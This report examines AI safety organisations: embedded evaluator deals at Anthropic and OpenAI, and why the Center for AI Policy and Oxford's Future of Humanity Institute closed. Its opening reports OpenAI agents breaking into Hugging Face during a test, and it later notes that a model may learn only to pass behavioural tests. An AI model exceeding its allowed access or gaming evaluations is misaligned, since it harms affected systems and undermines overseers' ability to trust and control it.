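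In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) "employee-like access", and named METR as an example. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. METR had tried a version of this at Anthropic in March, so it probably influenced the form of the pledges, but the break-in better explains their timing.

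Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In private, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published its terms in the most detail.

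| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing since October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Blocking findings | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
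| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within agreed categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of non-public information |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's power to redact, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the company has no veto. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. But readers may need the same information to judge the risk, and Anthropic decides which consideration matters more.

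OpenAI's power to stop publication is wider, because the most worrying behaviour may appear in a model it never releases. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes some protections. Transluce takes no payment except computing power and workspace, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI and may also explain their limits publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

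Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

There is some evidence that evaluators can disagree with the companies they evaluate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended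 on the redacted material.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. METR is not short of money, though, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

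AVERI asks for more than either agreement provides. METR's access at Anthropic is longer and deeper than access at the first of AVERI's four assurance levels. Transluce's six weeks of access are closer to that level, though with more confidential material than usual. Neither agreement could meet the highest level, because an evaluator can't rule out deception while the company controls the evaluator's access and chooses what to redact.

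AVERI's audits also depend on agreed standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check, and a model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to pass such tests. If Cotra is right, even full access wouldn't yet produce an audit in AVERI's sense. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

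### Whether scarce expertise gave small centres their opening

In these cases, small centres seem to have gained more from governments that were short of expertise than from legislatures where industry was organised. The British taskforce needed people who could test models, and the AI Office needed people who could turn a vague legal duty into working instructions. Both brought in new centres within months. FLI worked on the AI Act for more than two years, against an industry that had seven times as many meetings with senior Commission officials as civil society did. FLI's effect is harder to prove.

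The AI Act is still a serious counterexample, because its rules for general-purpose AI passed despite the companies' access and the opposition of three large countries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's experience also limits the claim. The institute had plenty of expertise in law and in how AI affects people, and the British government had little, but ministers were not looking for it. A shortage of expertise in government helps a centre only if officials know about it and want to fix it.

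The company cases need another explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI employ far more AI specialists than METR or Apollo. They lacked someone outside the company whom the public might believe. This gives an evaluator some bargaining power, since a company gains little credibility from an evaluator it visibly controls. But the evaluator also has a reason to avoid a public break, because it can't assess what the company doesn't let it see.

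Access that a centre gains by being useful is often easier to take away than a power set in law. AISI needs companies' consent to test unreleased models, and Anthropic could end METR's access. By contrast, the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Weakening that power would take a new law, though the delay to the high-risk rules showed that the EU can pass one within six months.

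## Why centres stall or close

A centre can have good access to officials and still run out of money. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, met congressional staff 406 times in under two years before it closed in 2025. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had millions of pounds it couldn't spend because its host faculty had stopped it from hiring.

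### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, many organisations were developing ideas and building influence to use later. CAIP wanted to write bills and lobby for them straight away, and to tell officials openly that it feared human extinction. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the volunteer team left soon after.

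Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, became executive director. In a public fundraising appeal in May 2025, he recalled writing model bills, managing staff, recruiting and, until October 2024, drafting all the grant applications. CAIP reached its full size of ten people only in January 2025.

CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to get a private audit, and a small government office could have blocked a model if the audit was inadequate. It also covered liability for catastrophes, reports on large sales of AI chips, and emergency powers against a system that was escaping human control. A year later CAIP rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, shifting work from officials to auditors.

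| Level | CAIP's record |
|---|---|
| Output | 406 meetings, 20 events, 14 research papers and a model bill |
| Uptake | Three offices accepted its edits to their bills; three quoted its support in press releases, out of about a dozen bills it endorsed |
| Decision | None of the three edited bills passed |
| Effect | None that anyone has traced |

The meetings averaged about 53 a quarter, in a Congress with 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. By 2025 CAIP had two lobbyists, who could keep up with only a few dozen offices. Outsiders can't check the edits because CAIP followed Washington custom and kept the offices' names secret. Green-Lowe fairly blamed the bills' failure on an unusually unproductive Congress, but even CAIP's best results did not change the law.

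CAIP was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Endorsing a bill takes little effort, but if no group does, congressional offices may conclude that experts don't consider the problem important.

Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to pass the model bill in any particular year. He wanted committee staff to know the bill and trust CAIP before a disaster made Congress act. CAIP closed too early to test that plan. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, reached Congress 14 months after his appeal.

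### Why CAIP's donors stopped giving

In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. CAIP spent about 80 hours finding each new employee but only about an hour raising that person's salary for a year. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. It needed $1.6 million a year, or $160,000 per employee, which was about a third of what AVERI planned to spend per employee. By May CAIP had $150,000 left, enough for five weeks.

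CAIP had asked eight funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, for money without success. They told it that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, or that other people had called CAIP a poor use of money. Green-Lowe said none of the eight offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work.

People who knew the funders gave a former CAIP researcher more specific criticisms. They thought CAIP had hired too fast, so some recruits didn't suit their jobs and the team lacked technical expertise. A reorganisation only partly fixed this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The hiring fits the timing better than the departures do, because much of the volunteer team had already left when CAIP raised money easily in 2024.

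Green-Lowe denied that bad budgeting or planning caused the deficit, but this is hard to accept because he had built a ten-person team with no guaranteed income. A six-month reserve of about $800,000 would have kept CAIP open into the autumn, when it might have received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

A reader of his appeal suspected that donors with money in AI companies don't want to slow the companies down, but noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped to fund CAIP. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, also supported some advocacy. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* (2025) reports that it had made large grants to both the charity and the lobbying arm of another Washington group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. CAIP's own mistakes therefore probably explain why these funders passed it over. But so few funders would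 pay for this kind of work that a poor reputation among them was enough to close it.

### Research or advocacy

CAIP's former staff also complain more broadly that people who fund AI safety spend far too much on research and too little on getting laws passed. The former researcher's best guess was that advocacy gets 2.5 per cent of $800 million a year, or $20 million. Both the share and the total are very uncertain. The share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent and the total from $400 million to $2 billion, so advocacy might get anywhere from $4 million to $300 million. The estimate covers only direct lobbying of the kind a 501(c)(4) does and leaves out most think-tank briefings.

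Green-Lowe counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and his former colleague thought five was more realistic. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which summarises a series of his articles, attributes this imbalance to the backgrounds of the funders' staff, who are mostly academic researchers. He counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts among those staff. Only one person was clearly a political expert, and he reached five by adding fractions for 15 others. If the five borderline people count fully as political experts, the ratio of researchers to political experts on the funders' staff falls from nearly four to one to about two to one.

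The right balance depends on how many good proposals are ready for someone to promote, which these ratios don't measure. Green-Lowe listed eleven proposals that researchers had suggested but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to legislators. That list is better evidence for his case than the headcounts.

Funders have reasons to be more careful with advocacy than with research. A bad research project usually just wastes money, but bad lobbying can make AI a partisan issue or help pass a harmful law. Congress rarely undoes its mistakes, fully repealing less than one law per two-year term on average. Some funders also worry that a weak group takes up congressional staff time that would have gone to a better one.

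CAIP's defenders answer that it built relationships with both parties, and that a law can include an expiry date. They also think a good meeting makes people want more meetings. In February 2025 CAIP brought 14 university teams to Congress to demonstrate the dangers of AI. Representative Bill Foster stayed for half an hour and has since attended other AI safety events. His example is weak evidence because he is only one congressman, and especially because he trained as a physicist. The danger of a bad law is the stronger objection, but it is mainly a reason to fund experienced lobbyists.

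Much more money has become available since then. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is twice the former researcher's estimate for a year of AI safety advocacy, although it comes from a company with its own interest in the laws. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, shortly after it turned CAIP down. In July 2026, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it put Caleb Watney of IFP in charge of its American AI policy grants. It may still prefer to fund research and education. Commenters on *Stop donating to AI safety research* named five AI policy grants of more than $1 million that it made in 2025, and all five seem to have gone to charities. A centre like CAIP could raise money more easily today, but might still struggle to find a foundation willing to fund lobbying for strict laws.

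### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began in 2005 with three years of funding and had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an account by one of its first researchers. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. FHI left a large part of it unspent. The faculty had little capacity to process new hires, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising.

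Ough found in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute (FHI) and the philosophy faculty valued different things. The philosophers wanted papers in leading journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might improve the world and the freedom to quickly hire programmers and other non-philosophers to work on them. An administrator counted 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered a grant to expand an FHI researcher's Covid forecasts to the whole world, but the project fell through because the university would have found the grant too hard to administer.

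The faculty had complaints too. A former FHI manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty had to pay for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. These were small matters, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it, and its director, Nick Bostrom, spent little time on the relationship. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which was badly received. In August 2021 a senior researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned. His resignation letter, which someone passed to the faculty, said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

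In January 2023, Bostrom learned that a critic was about to release a racist email Bostrom had written in 1996, so he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended and investigated him. In August, it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Until then, he could not contact his colleagues, and the university refused to discuss FHI's future with them because that was the director's job, so nobody could negotiate for the institute for about seven months.

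Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. FHI's short contracts had made this easier. Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss people, so FHI hired them for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to only about 30 per cent.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Oxford told Ough that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. Oxford gave no specific reason in that statement or in another reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. According to Bostrom, officials said that they lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email can't have started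 the dispute, though it may have made FHI harder to save.

Most of the detail comes from FHI's side, because the head of the faculty declined to comment. But Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound, and was slow to change its management as it grew. The Global Priorities Institute, a newer centre with more conventional academic work, outlived FHI in the same faculty. Oxford's rules were a serious burden, but they did not make closure inevitable.

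FHI's senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to work beside Bostrom, moving to the physics faculty or a college, and leaving Oxford. They stayed because they valued the university's name. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and had 40 full-time staff by the end of 2025, about as many as FHI at its peak. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020.

Much of FHI's work continued elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already become the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A project to collect experts' forecasts about AI became a separate organisation, AI Impacts. The philosopher Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance.

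### When a founder leaves

Jason Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021, a departure that CSET's main funder had named as a risk. The funder still gave CSET another large grant that August. Dewey Murdick, who already ran CSET's data science, took over and led it until 2025. Helen Toner, from the founding team, succeeded him.

CSET had a possible successor in house, money for several more years and a university that employed its staff. Its databases also helped, because officials could use them no matter who was director. FHI also had a university and plenty of money, but it had nobody who could take Bostrom's place when Oxford suspended him.

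Watney's departure from IFP was easier to absorb because he shared the job of chief executive with Alec Stapp, who stayed. Unrestricted funding also let IFP rearrange jobs without asking a donor. Tim Fist, who had directed its work on emerging technology, is now president. IFP had 35 people in May 2026, according to its *IFP Update* (2026). In its July update, it announced three more recruits and welcomed a new federal housing law. Five months is too short to know whether IFP will miss Watney's contacts and judgement.

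Watney's new job creates another problem, because he now oversees grants in a field where IFP, his former centre, competes for money. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) describes IFP as a grantee with an "incredible track record", and Watney wants to spread what he learned there to other policy organisations. The announcement mentions no rule that would keep him out of decisions about IFP or its rivals. Coefficient could publish one, and a centre that loses a leader to its funder should ask for it.

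A founder can also give up the top job without leaving. When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy appointed Jenny Marron as executive director, its co-founder Peter Wildeford became chief strategy officer. He had earlier stayed on at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with more than 60 staff, to work on AI after his co-chief executive took sole charge. This arrangement lets a centre keep the founder's knowledge and contacts, but it works only if staff don't go to the founder when they disagree with the new director.

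### Losing staff to AI companies

Jan Leike worked at FHI before leading OpenAI's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and later moved to Anthropic. Many other FHI researchers also work at AI companies. These moves spread a centre's ideas and may make the companies safer, but the centre has to train someone new and may lose a critic who knew the subject well.

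Pay makes this hard to prevent. In May 2026 IFP offered an engineer $165,000 to $245,000, which is generous for a think tank. Anthropic's advertised salary for an analyst at its institute started $50,000 above the top of that range. A centre can't match such salaries for everyone, but it can pay more to the two or three people who would be hardest to replace. It can also make sure that at least two staff know each important official, and take anyone who is negotiating for a job at a company off work about that company.

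### Advice that comes too early or helps the wrong side

CAIP's first proposal would have required licences for AI models above a certain ability threshold. Its first chief executive, Thomas Larsen, explained that the threshold was just above Llama 2, then the best model anyone could download. Llama 2 scored 68.9 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test. Larsen expected better free models to appear before any law passed, and said CAIP could raise the threshold. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, whose larger version scored about 82 per cent. A law with the original threshold would have applied to a model that people around the world had already downloaded. A bill can avoid this by letting a regulator update the threshold.

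Good work can also help the people it was meant to restrain. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that AI far cleverer than humans could be our last invention. Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In 2015 they helped to found OpenAI, whose products later sped up the race to build such systems. After his time at FHI, Leike helped to develop a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which was meant to make AI safer but also made chatbots much easier to sell. Musk and Altman might have founded OpenAI without the book, and somebody else would probably have found the training method.

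CSET's studies drew on public Chinese records. In 2023 China restricted foreign access to some of its data, partly in response to these studies and others by similar think tanks. Before publishing, a centre should consider who else will read the work and whether it will still have access to its sources afterwards.

### Surviving without a purpose

Sandberg takes some comfort that FHI did not outlive its usefulness. He warns that organisations can lose their mission and keep using money and people that something new could use better. Few centres admit to this, so clear cases are hard to find.

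The nearest example in this field of a centre that has outlived its purpose may be the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Briefly's *Head of UK's beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* reports that Jean Innes stepped down as chief executive after staff revolted and the government, the institute's biggest funder, demanded a change of direction. The institute is much larger than most new centres, and its staff would say it still has a purpose. But when the main funder and many of the staff object to how an institute is run, its survival is little evidence that it is still useful. A small centre can avoid drifting into this position by having its board vote every three years on whether to continue, with closure as a real option.

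### Closing well

Green-Lowe encouraged his staff to look for other jobs while he was still trying to save CAIP. He planned to use its last money to pay for unused holiday, unexpected bills and an operations manager to wind up the corporation. Before they left, the staff compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar group. But closing properly takes about three months, and CAIP had $150,000 when three months at its rate of spending would have cost $400,000.

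The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) deposited its final report in Oxford's permanent archive. The report is unusually frank and includes a chapter on the institute's failures. The university did not treat FHI's staff well during the closure. One researcher learned that FHI was closing from an IT worker who had come to collect his computer.

| Early sign | What it usually means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
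| Less than six months' costs in reserve and no signed grant to follow | A funder's ordinary delay could close the centre | Stop hiring, ask current donors for a bridging grant and set a date to start closing |
| Several donors say no without a clear reason | The centre's reputation has fallen | Ask someone the donors trust to find out why, and promise to keep their names secret |
| Two senior people leave within a year | Staff disagree about direction, or the director manages badly | Have a board member interview those who left, then settle the direction in writing |
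| Only the director can deal with the host or the main donor | The centre may not survive losing one person | Give a deputy a share of each relationship and name an acting director in advance |
| The host holds up routine hires and grants | The host no longer wants the centre, or can't manage it | Meet the host's leaders, and plan a move while the centre still has money and staff |
| Several of the best analysts leave for AI companies | Pay is too low, or the work has become frustrating | Raise pay for the hardest jobs to fill and share out contacts |
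| A proposal goes out of date before anyone adopts it | The advice came too early or was too specific | Let a regulator set the numbers, and review the proposal every six months |
| Companies quote the work more than the officials it was written for | It may be helping the wrong side | Ask officials what they need, and reconsider what to publish |
| Staff can't name a decision they hope to change | The purpose has gone | Have the board choose between a new purpose, a merger and closure |
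| Only three months' costs remain and no grant is likely | It is time to close | Tell staff and partners, pay what the centre owes, agree with donors what happens to unspent grants, pass on files and contacts, and publish an honest account |
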